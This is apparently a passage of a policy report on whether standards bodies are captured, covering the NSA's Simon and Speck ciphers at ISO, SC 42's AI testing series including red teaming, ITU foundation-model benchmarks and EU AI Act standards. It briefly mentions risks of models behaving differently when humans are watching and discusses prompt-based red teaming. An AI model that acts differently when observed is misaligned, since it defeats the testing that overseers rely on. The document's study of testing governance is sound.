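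Two members of the NSA design team led the initial study and then became the project's editors. Four national bodies responded to the first call for comments, with Russia and the United States in favour and Germany and Norway against. The next call dropped the question of whether the standard should include the ciphers. When experts raised security concerns in 2016, the editors replied that the decision to start the amendment "has already been made". Ashur and Luykx, who give this account, took part in the discussions as experts and are openly critical of the NSA, so their account is not neutral.

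Much of the argument concerned the ciphers' safety margin. These ciphers scramble data in repeated rounds, and the margin is the share of rounds that known attacks cannot yet reach. More rounds make a cipher safer but slower. In 2017 the designers finally published an explanation, in which they put the margins at around 30 percent on average and above 25 percent in every case. Experts on the committee combined figures from the same document and calculated that no version of Speck had a margin above 18.2 percent.

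The editors called this a misunderstanding but would not explain how they had chosen the number of rounds. They also refused to tell the meeting whether the NSA knew of attacks that academics had not published. In a separate statement on the project, the NSA says it knows of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers.

National bodies voted three times on whether the draft should advance:

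| Ballot | Approve | Disapprove | Share approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Late 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The second ballot passed the two-thirds mark that allows a committee to presume consensus. But the working group decided that sustained opposition remained and asked for a third ballot, which fell short. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained. SC 27 later confirmed the cancellation.

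A few countries decided the matter. In the first ballot, 26 national bodies abstained and 23 took a side. Many national bodies lack the expertise to evaluate a cipher, and some approve proposals by default when they can't evaluate them. Without a few delegations that included working cryptographers, the draft would probably have passed.

The refusal may also have kept out sound ciphers. The working group said that the available information did not inspire enough confidence, and that it was not judging the ciphers' security or quality. Some of the opposition was surely a reaction to who had designed them. Still, the experts were asking for an explanation that other designers routinely provide, and the NSA could have answered much of the opposition by giving one.

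Despite the decision, ISO published two standards in November 2018 for using the ciphers in radio-frequency identification tags, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. A different subcommittee is responsible for that series, and SC 27's objections did not bind it. That subcommittee must have started work well before the refusal, since seven months is too short to develop an ISO standard, so the NSA did not simply move a rejected proposal elsewhere.

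### Who knew enough to object, and who had the right?

IEEE and SC 27 intervened before publication, and in both, people who understood the technology had a formal way to interrupt the work. Intel and Motorola could appeal while the group was still drafting, and the sceptical cryptographers could persuade their national bodies to vote no. European governments used a similar opportunity to object to the ITU's face recognition item before it was finished.

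Carlon knew as much about conduit as Intel knew about radio, and it also had a right of appeal. But NFPA's appeal bodies let the packed vote stand, and Carlon took eight years to win in the Supreme Court. By then NFPA had already allowed Carlon's tube for four years, so the judgment came too late to correct the Code, though the damages may still have deterred others.

Objectors also did better where the body could apply a general principle. IEEE's rule against domination and SC 27's definition of consensus both allowed people to consider more than the number of valid votes. The Swedish institute had no such principle and needed a double vote. But a competitor can also invoke general principles to delay a standard it dislikes, as Qualcomm accused its rivals of doing.

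Most of the successful objectors had a product to protect. The cryptographers were the exception, but their field is unusual because academics build careers on breaking other people's designs. Without either motive, it is less clear who would have spent years disputing a technical document. FFII, the Swedish campaign group, helped expose the packing in Sweden, but neither it nor any other consumer or public-interest group had a vote at ISO.

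A packed vote is also easier to detect than a hidden flaw. Everyone at the meetings in Sweden and at NFPA could see the newcomers, but proof of the NSA's role in Dual_EC depended on a leak from inside the agency. The known cases therefore probably undercount hidden flaws more than they do packed votes.

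## Who shapes AI testing standards at ISO and IEC?

Most AI standards at ISO and IEC come from SC 42, a subcommittee of JTC 1, the committee that handled Microsoft's Office Open XML. SC 42 has grown fast since its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018. In October 2023 it had 37 participating members, 23 observing members and 20 published documents, according to Diab's *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (2023). By September 2025 it had 49 participating members, 26 observing members, 40 published documents and 61 active projects, according to the subcommittee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). More than 800 experts were taking part, and about 250 people attend each of its twice-yearly plenary meetings.

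The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides SC 42's secretariat, and ISO lists Wael Diab, also from ANSI, as chair until the end of 2027. Experts draft the texts in five working groups and in six joint groups that SC 42 shares with other committees. One of the joint groups, JWG 2, is responsible for testing. Both its convenors, Adam Leon Smith and Stuart Reid, come from the British national body.

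In July 2025 SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the firms that audit companies against the committee's management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A company can therefore be certified by a qualified auditor before SC 42 has finished a standard for testing the company's chatbot.

### How many votes it takes

By default, the ISO/IEC Directives require a simple majority of the P-members voting. That is enough to register a preliminary work item, a topic that experts explore before anyone formally proposes a standard. A new project needs two-thirds of the P-members voting, and in a committee of this size at least five of them must also nominate experts. A Technical Specification, which ISO and IEC use for subjects that are still developing, also needs two-thirds.

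A full International Standard needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative, including those of national bodies outside the committee. ISO (2024) expresses the second requirement as approval by at least 75 percent of the member bodies that vote. Abstentions don't count in either calculation.

If all 49 P-members vote yes or no and nobody else votes, the numbers are:

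| Decision | Yes votes needed | No votes that block it |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary work item | 25 | 25 |
| New project | 33 | 17 |
| Technical Specification | 33 | 17 |
| International Standard | 37 | 13 |

Votes from O-members can raise the number of objections needed to block an International Standard, shown in the last row. If all 26 O-members vote yes, blocking it takes 17 P-members rather than 13. Abstentions lower the number needed. When SC 27 first voted on the NSA's ciphers, only 23 national bodies voted yes or no. With that turnout in SC 42, eight no votes would block a Technical Specification.

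No country comes close to these numbers alone, but a bloc as large as the nineteen European states that opposed the ITU's face recognition text could block any new project or standard in SC 42.

The testing documents discussed below are all planned as Technical Specifications, so they skip the three-month ballot in which every ISO member can vote and collect comments in its own country. The final ballot on the first document ran from 9 June to 4 August 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). The documents most likely to affect how people test chatbots therefore get less outside scrutiny than a full standard would.

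The committee had twelve more P-members in September 2025 than in October 2023. By comparison, eleven countries upgraded to P-membership before the Office Open XML ballot. Twelve votes are more than a third of the 33 needed to start a project. But the recent growth doesn't look like vote packing, because the committee has gained members every year and nobody has tied the growth to a contested ballot.

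Governments are nonetheless competing for the goodwill of new participants, especially in South-East Asia. Singapore and ANSI planned a workshop on AI standards for the region's governments alongside the April 2026 plenary, according to IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). China has set up a working group on standards for the same region and started joint AI projects with Laos and Cambodia, according to People's Daily Overseas Edition's *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026). Training helps countries that would otherwise have no informed view, but it would become a problem if the trainers also told them how to vote.

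### One vote, many experts

China has one vote in SC 42, about 2 percent of the P-members' total. Sun Wei of the State Administration for Market Regulation told People's Daily Overseas Edition that China also has 155 expert registrations there. The original Chinese refers to registrations rather than people, so someone who joins three working groups is counted three times. Chinese experts would make up at most 19 percent of the 800 experts the committee reported in 2025 if each belonged to just one group, and less than 10 percent if they belonged to two on average. Sun also gave a larger figure, nearly 400, for all AI work at ISO and IEC.

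Some registered experts may also be inactive. In its *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42*, the Bureau of Indian Standards reviewed its experts, marked some "No further response", and wanted to remove one who had left the employer he was registered under. Other countries' lists may contain similar cases, so registrations are an even weaker measure of influence than contributions are at the ITU.

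Active experts matter because working groups settle most of the text before any country votes. These experts attend the calls, write comments and suggest wording that others may accept without much thought. Even if P-members supply all the experts, they average about 16 each for 61 active projects. Many countries must therefore vote on drafts that none of their own people helped to write. A country with experts in every working group, as China says it has, can comment early on every draft.

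An expert can help shape a proposal without committing their country to it, as an Indian project on the reliability of AI systems shows. Minutes from BIS record that British and Chinese experts suggested a new title, "Reliability Assessment of AI Systems", in May 2024, and that everyone in the working group agreed. Five months later, when the committee considered whether to put the project to a ballot under that title, the British national body objected.

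### How each country prepares its position

National bodies usually have a mirror committee, in which companies, universities and public agencies agree on the country's comments and choose its experts. China's is the AI subcommittee of its national committee for information technology. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, a research institute under the industry ministry, hosts its secretariat, and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) casts China's vote. Sun said the government looks for experts in leading companies, universities and research institutes and trains them in international rules.

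This gives the Chinese state more say over the national position than the American government normally has through ANSI, a private association. It is also an ordinary way to prepare for ISO meetings, and India's public agency does much the same. A mirror committee raises a concern about capture if it orders experts to misrepresent their technical judgement, or if one company controls it. The public record doesn't show either happening in China.

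### Who holds the posts

The table below counts convenors, editorships and formal objections. The convenors are those listed in the 2025 business plan, including the leaders of joint groups. The editorships are the 27 that the committee renewed at its October 2024 meeting, so the count excludes editors appointed at other times. The objections are those made at the same meeting, as recorded in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024).

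| National body | Convenors, 2025 | Editorships renewed, 2024 | Objections, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| EU countries | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Japan | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| India | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| China | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Others | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 27 | 16 |

Europeans had the largest share of these posts. Counting the United Kingdom and Switzerland, they held eight of the 15 convenorships and 11 of the 27 editorships. The United States had fewer, but it held the chair and the secretariat, which carry more procedural power.

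China's own figures are higher. According to Sun, two Chinese experts now lead working groups, making up 40 percent of the convenors. That percentage excludes the joint groups. With them included, China has two of 15 posts, or 13 percent, if the number of posts is unchanged. The 2025 plan names only one Chinese convenor, Ning Sun, whose group covers computing methods. The committee had appointed the convenors of three other groups until 2027, so the second Chinese convenor probably leads the group on data, which an American led in 2025.

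Such a change would be unusual, because convenorships tend to stay in one country. By 2025, three of the five working groups had replaced their convenor with someone from the same country, judging by the officers listed in ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). Two of the new convenors had been their group's secretary. This gives the countries that joined early a lasting advantage, though it also keeps people who know the work in charge.

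Sun's count of 29 general AI standards led by China is also hard to compare with SC 42's total. Xinhua lists human-computer interaction among their subjects, and JTC 1 has a separate subcommittee for user interfaces, so some of the 29 probably come from outside SC 42. Even if all of them were SC 42's, they would be fewer than a third of its 101 published and active projects. China's total of 78 international standards is easy to confuse with the 78 national standards that the newspaper says China is translating into 12 languages. The translations may help Chinese companies abroad, but the standards remain national.

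### Where the companies are

Companies are harder to find in these records than countries, because SC 42 lists its officers by national body and not by employer. An editor listed under Canada or Germany may work for a multinational, a university or a consultancy. ISO's experts are supposed to act independently, but checking for a conflict of interest requires knowing who pays them. IEEE tightened its rules on disclosing this information after the 802.20 dispute.

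OpenAI employs Esther Tetruashvily to lead its standards work, but ISO does not list the company as having liaison status with SC 42. Its staff could still take part through ANSI or another national body. No public list connects OpenAI with a convenorship or editorship in SC 42, but these lists would not show such a connection even if one existed. The evidence does not show how much influence OpenAI has.

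Liaison organisations can read documents, comment and send experts, but they can't vote. They include industry groups such as MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, as well as Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Public-interest groups thus have a formal way to take part, which human rights experts largely lacked in the ITU's face recognition work. Liaisons can also initiate projects, and the OECD proposed one that is now on the work programme.

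### When the United States and Britain objected

The October 2024 plenary near Paris is a useful test of whether the country with the chair gets the decisions it wants. The committee passed 34 resolutions, nine of them over at least one objection. Britain objected six times, the United States four times, and China not at all.

Six of the resolutions sent proposed projects to a ballot, and five of them met objections. The nominated editors were Indian for three of those five projects, Chinese for one and South Korean for one. The only project without an objection had a Japanese nominee. Britain and the United States opposed the project with the Chinese nominee, on describing machine learning models, and seven countries abstained. Australia and Germany joined them in opposing a project with an Indian nominee, on the quality of generative AI output. Both projects went to a ballot anyway, and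 by September 2025 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 counted model description and output quality among its new areas of work.

The resolutions don't include reasons for the objections, so the objectors may have disliked the drafts, feared overlap with existing projects or distrusted the proposers. Rivalry with China can't explain most of the pattern, since India's proposals met more opposition. Having an American chair and secretariat did not enable the United States to block projects it opposed.

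Outsiders can examine this meeting only because the Bureau of Indian Standards put the resolutions on its website. ISO's own site requires a user account to view SC 42's working documents.

### The testing series

The October 2024 plenary also created the series *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*, numbered ISO/IEC 42119. Only Germany abstained. The series and two related projects now stand as follows:

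| Document | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published November 2025 |
| 42119-3 | Verification and validation analysis | Draft Technical Specification |
| 42119-7 | Red teaming | In a working group since April 2025 |
| 42119-8 | Testing generative systems that answer text with text | Working group draft |
| 25568 | Addressing risks in generative AI | Committee draft, May 2026 |
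| No number yet | Safety of AI models, systems and applications | Preliminary work item |

Part 2 contains requirements and guidance, according to ISO (2025). Part 3 covers how to analyse whether a system meets its specification and its users' needs. Both apply to every kind of AI, so neither covers chatbots in detail.

Part 7 will offer guidance on red teaming for any AI technology. It will cover terminology, the choice of objectives and lines of attack, and methods for planning and carrying out the exercise (ISO/IEC, 2025). Because the guidance is not mandatory, a tester could depart from it and still claim to have followed the document.

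### Singapore's proposal

Part 8 comes closest to a safety test for chatbots, and it will include requirements. Singapore presented it as its own initiative when it hosted the SC 42 plenary in April 2026, ten months after national bodies had finished voting on the project. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, two government agencies, said the document builds on their domestic testing tools and would make results easier to reproduce and compare.

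Singapore's proposal shows how a single country can change the committee's priorities. In its 2025 road map, the testing group still used the number 42119-8 for a document on systems that keep learning after release, and put that work at least five years away. Enough countries agreed that Singapore's subject was more urgent.

BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the British consultation page, reproduces the proposal's rationale, which is that methods for testing these systems are fragmented and industry, "including model developers", increasingly wants standard ones. In Part 8, red teaming means attacking a system through its prompts. This excludes data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and model inversion (extracting information about that data from the model). The drafters' reason was that governments and companies mostly red-team through prompts today. SC 27, the security subcommittee,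 is writing separate guidance on attacks against AI systems, so the omission may be a sensible division of labour.

More importantly, Part 8 will not set numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts. It will describe what a tester should cover and how to approach the evaluation. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in 200 prompts of a certain kind. A tester who tries 50 independent prompts has a 78 percent chance of seeing no dangerous answer, while a tester who tries 1,000 has a less than 1 percent chance. If Part 8 stays as planned, both testers might comply with it, even though their results would hardly be comparable.

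There are good reasons not to set a fixed minimum sample size. The right size depends on how rare and how harmful the failure is, and a minimum can easily become the number of tests everyone runs. The planned documentation rules could also let a buyer see that a developer had tried only 50 prompts. But developers with weak systems would gain most from the flexibility, so a reviewer should look at who argues for it in the working group and whether anyone proposes a rule linking sample size to risk.

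Part 8 will take some of its method from Part 7 and from ISO/IEC 23282, a planned standard for evaluating systems that process language. Both were unfinished when Singapore made its proposal. The drafters intend to make some of 23282 binding by reference, so an expert who wants to change how Part 8 measures a chatbot may have to join a different group, led by a French convenor, where the discussion attracts less attention.

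### The editor and the next safety project

James Gealy edits Part 8. He is head of standardisation at SaferAI, a French non-profit that models AI risks, and previously tested spacecraft at Northrop Grumman and Airbus, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). He also leads the preliminary item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, and co-edits a European standard on AI risk management.

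An editor from a safety organisation has less reason than a developer's employee to write an easy test, but SaferAI would gain standing if the standards adopted its approach to risk. A group that relies on one person for several texts may also find it hard to replace or contradict him. Gealy's drafts should be checked against what the group agreed, as should those of an editor from Huawei or Microsoft. There is no public sign that his drafts differ from what was agreed.

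The preliminary item imposes no requirements yet. It has no agreed test or draft standard, and the committee can drop it without a ballot. Under the Directives, it lapses if nobody turns it into a formal proposal within three years. It matters because its title includes models, whereas most of SC 42's work is about the systems built on them or the organisations that run them. Experts who join now can help decide what "safety" covers before national bodies vote on a scope.

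### China's guidance on generative AI risks

China proposed ISO/IEC 25568 in April 2024, in SAC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024). The form named Qing An, at an Alibaba email address, as project leader. National bodies voted on the project between October 2024 and January 2025. The ballot form, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), listed the committee as the proposer but had word for word the same scope as China's proposal. The committee had taken up the proposal and An's email address was still on the form, so nothing suggests concealment, but a reader who saw only the ballot form would not learn that the text began with the Chinese national body.

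ISO's 2024 outline, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, describes a document that will guide organisations on how to identify, analyse and reduce risks, and on which participants should deal with each one. The document sets no pass mark. The outline's eight objectives cover areas such as human autonomy, fairness, privacy and resistance to attack. Several would be familiar to Western safety researchers, including those on the risks of models behaving differently when humans are watching and of easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

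Under accuracy, the outline says that generated content needs to align with "mainstream social values and objective laws". The phrase resembles the "socialist core values" in China's national standard, but it is vaguer and doesn't specify which society's values count. A government could use it to present political censorship as a matter of accuracy. The fairness objective works against this, since it calls for content that reflects various preferences in society.

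The other passage, on misuse, says that malicious users are hard to manage at the level of the model, so the companies that provide platforms and services should manage them, and no single participant should answer for what such users do. The accompanying table assigns malicious use to AI providers and regulators and does not mention model developers. That would suit Alibaba, which releases models that anyone can download and run, but it would equally suit American and European companies that do the same. The position also has a fair technical argument behind it, because a developer can't monitor a model running on somebody else's computer. The counter-argument is that developers can make misuse harder through training and can decide not to release a dangerous model.

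SAC aimed for the project to reach the committee draft stage in August 2025, but ISO/IEC (2026) date that stage to May 2026. Outsiders can see that the scope has not changed, but not whether the draft still contains either passage.

Chinese officials already treat the guidance as an achievement. People's Daily Overseas Edition called it the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. A specialist at the China Electronics Standardization Institute told the newspaper that Chinese model companies could cite the guidance directly in content moderation, model evaluation and compliance work. That makes its wording on values more important, because companies could later use an ISO document to justify rules that began in one country.

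### Is there capture here?

None of this evidence meets the test for capture. The American posts give the United States an opportunity for it, but the country lost the publicly visible disputes. Britain leads the testing group, but no one has identified a British company or agency that benefited from a particular test clause. Singapore is promoting methods it already uses at home, much as China does, and other countries voted to take up the work.

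The Chinese-led guidance is the strongest candidate because its outline contains specific clauses that could benefit the Chinese government or the project leader's employer. But SAC put those clauses in a document that every P-member could read before voting, which is ordinary influence. The case would be stronger if the next draft ignored a working group decision to remove the phrase on social values or to give model developers some responsibility for misuse. National bodies can check this by comparing the 2024 outline, the comments and the committee draft. They have until the final ballot to object, and if all 49 P-members vote, 17 of them can stop the text.

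## Who wrote the ITU's tests for foundation models, and how were they approved?

SC 42 is still drafting its test for chatbots, but in 2025 the ITU finished two standards for testing foundation models, the general-purpose models behind many AI products. Together they make up the ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025). The ITU approved the benchmark, F.748.44, in March and the general framework, F.748.77, in December.

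Both come from Study Group 21, which first met in January 2025. It combines the ITU's cable television group with Study Group 16, the multimedia group that dropped the face recognition text in 2021.

### What the texts measure

F.748.44 begins with the parts of a benchmark: the abilities to test, the data sets, the method and the testing tool. It sets requirements under six headings: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. The last main clause covers automated and manual evaluation, and an appendix gives use cases. According to ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*, the data sets include multiple-choice and subjective questions at several levels of difficulty. A computer can mark multiple-choice answers against a key, but answers to subjective questions need a judge, so whoever instructs the judges can influence the scores.

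F.748.77 describes how to organise an assessment. According to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, an assessor works out what the assessment needs, prepares the environment and data, tests the model, analyses the results and may publish them. The framework's six dimensions are functionality, accuracy, reliability, security, interactivity and applicability. Under the standard, testing tools should give consistent results, disclose their metrics and avoid favouring particular models or technologies. This is a sensible safeguard against skewed tests, but somebody independent needs to check the tools.

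ITU registered the general framework in August 2023 and the benchmark, which is part of that framework, ten months later. But the benchmark was ready first, after seven months of work.

Related texts set out measures of how well or how fast particular kinds of model work. F.748.74, on models that handle several media, uses word error rate, which measures mistakes in transcribed speech, and BLEU, which compares a machine's translation with a human one. Others cover image models, forecasting models, and how quickly a language model starts to answer.

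Judging by its contents page, the same is true of ITU's *Requirements and evaluation methods of artificial intelligence agents* (F.748.46, 2025). An agent is a system that carries out tasks in several steps with some independence. ITU divides the requirements into perception and cognition, planning, memory and execution, and an appendix gives formulae for common indicators. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* cites F.748.46 as its work on what agents can do and how to evaluate them, and leaves the security risks of agents to Study Group 17. A tester who used only F.748.46 could therefore give an agent high marks for planning and execution without checking whether it might plan or do something harmful.

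### What is missing

No heading in F.748.44 or F.748.46 mentions dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. None mentions safeguards either, such as refusing a harmful request. The text under the headings may still address these topics, and "reliability" could cover some of them.

The meaning of "security" in F.748.77 is also unclear, because ITU's official summary doesn't define it or reliability. CADE describes the six dimensions together as covering performance across tasks, robustness to errors or adversarial inputs, and safe operation in practice. Adversarial inputs are designed to make a system fail, so an assessment could include some red teaming. But a model can withstand all such inputs and still give dangerous help to a user who simply asks for it.

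A benchmark that measures only ability can even give a safer model a lower score. Suppose 30 of its 1,000 knowledge questions ask how to make toxic substances, and refusals are marked wrong. A model that answers all 30 correctly will score three percentage points higher than an otherwise identical model that refuses them, so a buyer choosing by score would pick the model that answers. There is no sign that F.748.44 contains such questions.

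Chinese organisations have experience writing safety tests. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, which support other ITU texts on AI, helped to draft China's national standard for generative AI services. Chinese organisations may have left safety out of the ITU's tests because other governments would probably have refused to endorse the national standard's "socialist core values", or they may just have wanted a way to compare products.

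### Who wrote them

ITU publishes the editors' names but not their employers. It lists four editors for F.748.44 and seven for F.748.77. The field for members that support the work is blank in both entries. ITU's *Consent* (2025), the final draft of F.748.44, names its source only as the item's editor, and only ITU members can open the document.

Three related texts do name their supporters:

| Text | Subject | Route | Approval | Supporting members on record |
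|---|---|---|---|---|
| F.748.44 | Benchmark for foundation models | AAP | 16 March 2025 | None |
| F.748.46 | AI agents | AAP | 16 March 2025 | China's industry ministry, a Nanjing AI research institute, China Telecom |
| F.748.56 | AI-generated content | TAP | 17 October 2025 | Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent |
| F.748.57 | Generative AI in multimedia applications | TAP | 17 October 2025 | Digital currency institute of the People's Bank of China, Baidu, China Mobile, China Unicom |
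| F.748.77 | General framework for foundation models | AAP | 14 December 2025 | None |

All ten supporters are Chinese, and they include a ministry and part of the central bank. Chinese companies are overrepresented among the ITU-T items that name supporters, so those items are a poor guide to who proposed the rest, including the two texts with blank fields.

Yuntao Wang, an editor of F.748.44, F.748.46 and F.748.57, appears to work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. All five texts belong to Question 5, and ITU (2025) lists Wang Yuntao as the contact for that Question's meetings, with a CAICT email address.

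The other editors are harder to identify. A report on AI standards by 呼, 杨 and colleagues (2025) lists contributors at China Telecom, Zhejiang Lab and the Chinese Academy of Sciences whose names match those of some editors. Many people share the same Chinese name once it is written in Latin letters, so these matches still need to be checked.

The posts above Question 5 are more mixed. Noah Luo of Huawei chairs Study Group 21, but its eleven vice-chairs come from eleven other countries and include employees of Ericsson, Nokia and the British government. Question 5 reports to a working party co-chaired by Justin Ridge of Nokia and Yuan Zhang of China Telecom. It is hard to argue that China controlled the approval of these tests without explaining why Ridge and the vice-chairs accepted it.

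### Fifty-one days and fifty-eight days

Both foundation model texts went through the Alternative Approval Process (AAP), the ITU's fast route. The ITU lists F.748.44 and F.748.46 as receiving consent on 24 January 2025 and approval on 16 March, 51 days later. It lists F.748.77 as receiving consent on 17 October 2025 and approval on 14 December, 58 days later.

The dates suggest that nobody raised a serious objection. The four-week last call and the additional three-week review that normally follows substantive comments take 49 days together. For F.748.44, this would have left two days to post the draft and revise it, which is hardly enough. F.748.77 would have had nine, so the additional review is possible but still unlikely.

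Silence is weak evidence of agreement, though, because members had so much to read. At its January meeting, the study group consented to 43 texts, 16 of them from Question 5, and started 67 new work items, 19 of them in Question 5. The final draft of F.748.44 went online on 23 January, the day before consent. Members who had followed the Question's sessions would have known what was in it, but delegates from other parts of the study group had about a day to read it before the decision, followed by the last call period.

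People outside the ITU see the texts even later. CADE reports that ITU published F.748.77 on 11 March 2026, 87 days after approving it, which was longer than the approval process had taken. At the end of August 2026, ITU's *Requirements and evaluation metrics for large language model operators* (2026), numbered F.748.91, was in force but not yet published.

### The generative AI texts that took the slow route

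Study Group 16 passed the two TAP texts in the table on to its successor, along with other generative AI items. ITU's *Artificial intelligence generated content* (2025), formerly F.AIGC-GFR, became F.748.56. ITU's *Technical requirements and assessment methods of generative artificial intelligence enabled multimedia applications* (2025), formerly F.RA-GAI, became F.748.57.

The January 2025 meeting determined that both drafts were mature. In April, the ITU circular *电信标准化局第24号通函* (2025) asked member states whether the study group could consider them for approval. Governments had until 24 September to reply, and any that refused were supposed to give their reasons and suggest changes. The study group approved both drafts on 17 October.

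Any government at the meeting could have blocked the tests. Their approval doesn't show how many governments replied to the circular or whether any got the wording changed.

It is not obvious why these texts needed TAP and the foundation model texts did not. According to ITU, F.748.57 covers result quality, task range, model capability and user interaction, followed by test metrics and methods. F.748.56 includes a framework for benchmarking models. Much of this resembles F.748.44 and F.748.77, and no heading in either TAP text mentions safety. ITU also registered F.RA-GAI one day after the general framework that became F.748.77.

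Members may have chosen TAP because the title included the words "generative AI". In 2023 governments were worried about fake images and text, while "foundation model" was mostly a specialists' term. According to ITU, TAP also covered two other items that Study Group 16 passed on, one on AI-generated text and one on AI-generated audio. If members chose the route by title, they did what they had probably done with the surveillance texts.

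Governments had a good opportunity to ask for F.748.77 to go through TAP as well, but there is no public sign that any did. The study group sent it to AAP on the same day that it approved the two TAP texts, so the delegates who cared about generative AI had reason to attend.

### Who uses these tests?

ITU says that F.748.44 can help industry analyse and improve models, and help users build and select products, so its intended readers include buyers. But no government is known to have adopted F.748.44 or F.748.77 as a national standard, and no known tender or certification scheme requires either. The AI Standards Hub lists F.748.44 and F.748.46 in its catalogue, which makes them easier to find but isn't evidence that anyone uses them.

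Some use may have gone unnoticed, since tenders are scattered across many countries and languages. F.748.77 has also been public for less than a year. Adoption is most likely in countries without their own AI testing institutes, because some African and Asian governments already turn ITU standards into regulation. Trade rules that favor international test methods could also help adoption.

### Capture, absence or indifference?

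One reason to suspect capture is that every supporter on record is Chinese, as is the institute that employs the only editor whose employer is fairly clear. Chinese developers sell foundation models and would benefit from an international test that suited them. A ministry also backed F.748.46, which then went through the approval process that doesn't involve formally consulting other governments.

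That is a motive and an opportunity, but it doesn't show that anyone skewed a clause. There is no record of a rejected alternative. The most obvious candidate for a skewed choice is the lack of safety tests, but leaving them out would suit American and European developers just as well, and nobody is known to have proposed such tests and had them rejected. A better check would be to run the same Chinese and foreign models through F.748.44 and through an independent benchmark of the same abilities. If the Chinese models consistently ranked higher under F.748.44, the next step would be to find out who chose the questions.

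More likely, few others turned up. Study Group 21 had 499 participants from 39 countries at its January meeting, so the group as a whole was not exclusively Chinese. Its work on video coding, which it shares with ISO and IEC, drew about 400 participants and 200 technical contributions. Western organisations attend when they have something at stake. The contact for the video coding work has an address at Dolby, the American audio and video company, and someone from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, leads the group's work on showing whether media are authentic.

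Following Question 5 was also inexpensive. It planned two online meetings of two days each between January and October 2025, while F.748.77 was still in draft. An AI developer or a government institute with ITU membership could have joined from its own office. But ITU's summary gives no attendance figures for Question 5, so others may have attended and said little.

They may have stayed away because the texts have so little force. A chatbot company loses nothing today by ignoring F.748.44, whereas a video equipment maker can't ignore a video format. On this view, the others had good reason to stay away, and the Chinese organisations did the work that nobody else wanted. This explanation fits the evidence better than capture does.

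It was still an unbalanced way to write a test. If a regulator adopts F.748.44 in a few years, the developers and safety researchers who stayed away will have to argue for revising a list of abilities they could have helped draft.

### What governments decided in Doha

The ITU's mandate on AI comes mainly from Resolution 214, which governments adopted in 2022. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* sorts the organisation's AI activities into three groups: solutions and knowledge, skills and capacity, and standards and policy. Governments had a chance to change the resolution when the plenipotentiary conference, the ITU's highest decision-making body, met in Doha in November 2026.

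The United States wanted to narrow the ITU's resolution on artificial intelligence. Anthony Rutkowski reported in *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a CircleID opinion piece published before the conference, that the American proposal would prohibit ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. It would also replace "artificial intelligence" in the text with "super intelligence". Rutkowski considered the five other proposals modest. They came from African, Arab and European groups of states, from Australia, and jointly from China, India and Vietnam.

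The conference ended on 27 November. The 179 governments taking part agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international AI standards and help developing countries build skills, according to *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026). None of the priorities Gibson lists mentions testing. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that only authorised ITU users can read the provisional Final Acts, so outsiders can't yet check what became of the American proposal.

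A ban on governance work would probably not have affected the existing benchmarks, because ITU presents them as tools for comparing products. It would have made it harder to add the missing tests for dangerous capabilities and safeguards, because any member who proposed one would first have had to show that it was not regulation.

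## How much have companies shaped the standards behind the EU AI Act?

The European Union gives its own AI standards much more force than the ITU's tests for foundation models, which no law is known to require. A company that follows an EU standard is presumed to meet the matching part of the AI Act. Company employees and consultants do much of the drafting, but in the one content dispute that outsiders can follow closely, the large technology companies did not get the text they reportedly wanted.

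### From a request to a legal presumption

The AI Act's most detailed rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in courts, schools or critical infrastructure. Their providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data and make the systems accurate. The Act does not specify how much bias or risk is acceptable, and leaves much of this to harmonised standards. *Standardised bias?*, a commentary in Internet Policy Review, describes the resulting dilemma for a standards body, which can either settle such questions itself, arguably without the legitimacy to do so, or seek a consensus that may be impossible.

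The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, had existed since June 2021 and has five working groups. The Commission left out ETSI, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025).

A working group's finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body and the national bodies vote. A formal vote normally follows. The enquiry vote depends on population as well as the number of countries, so winning over several small countries helps a company less than it would at ISO.

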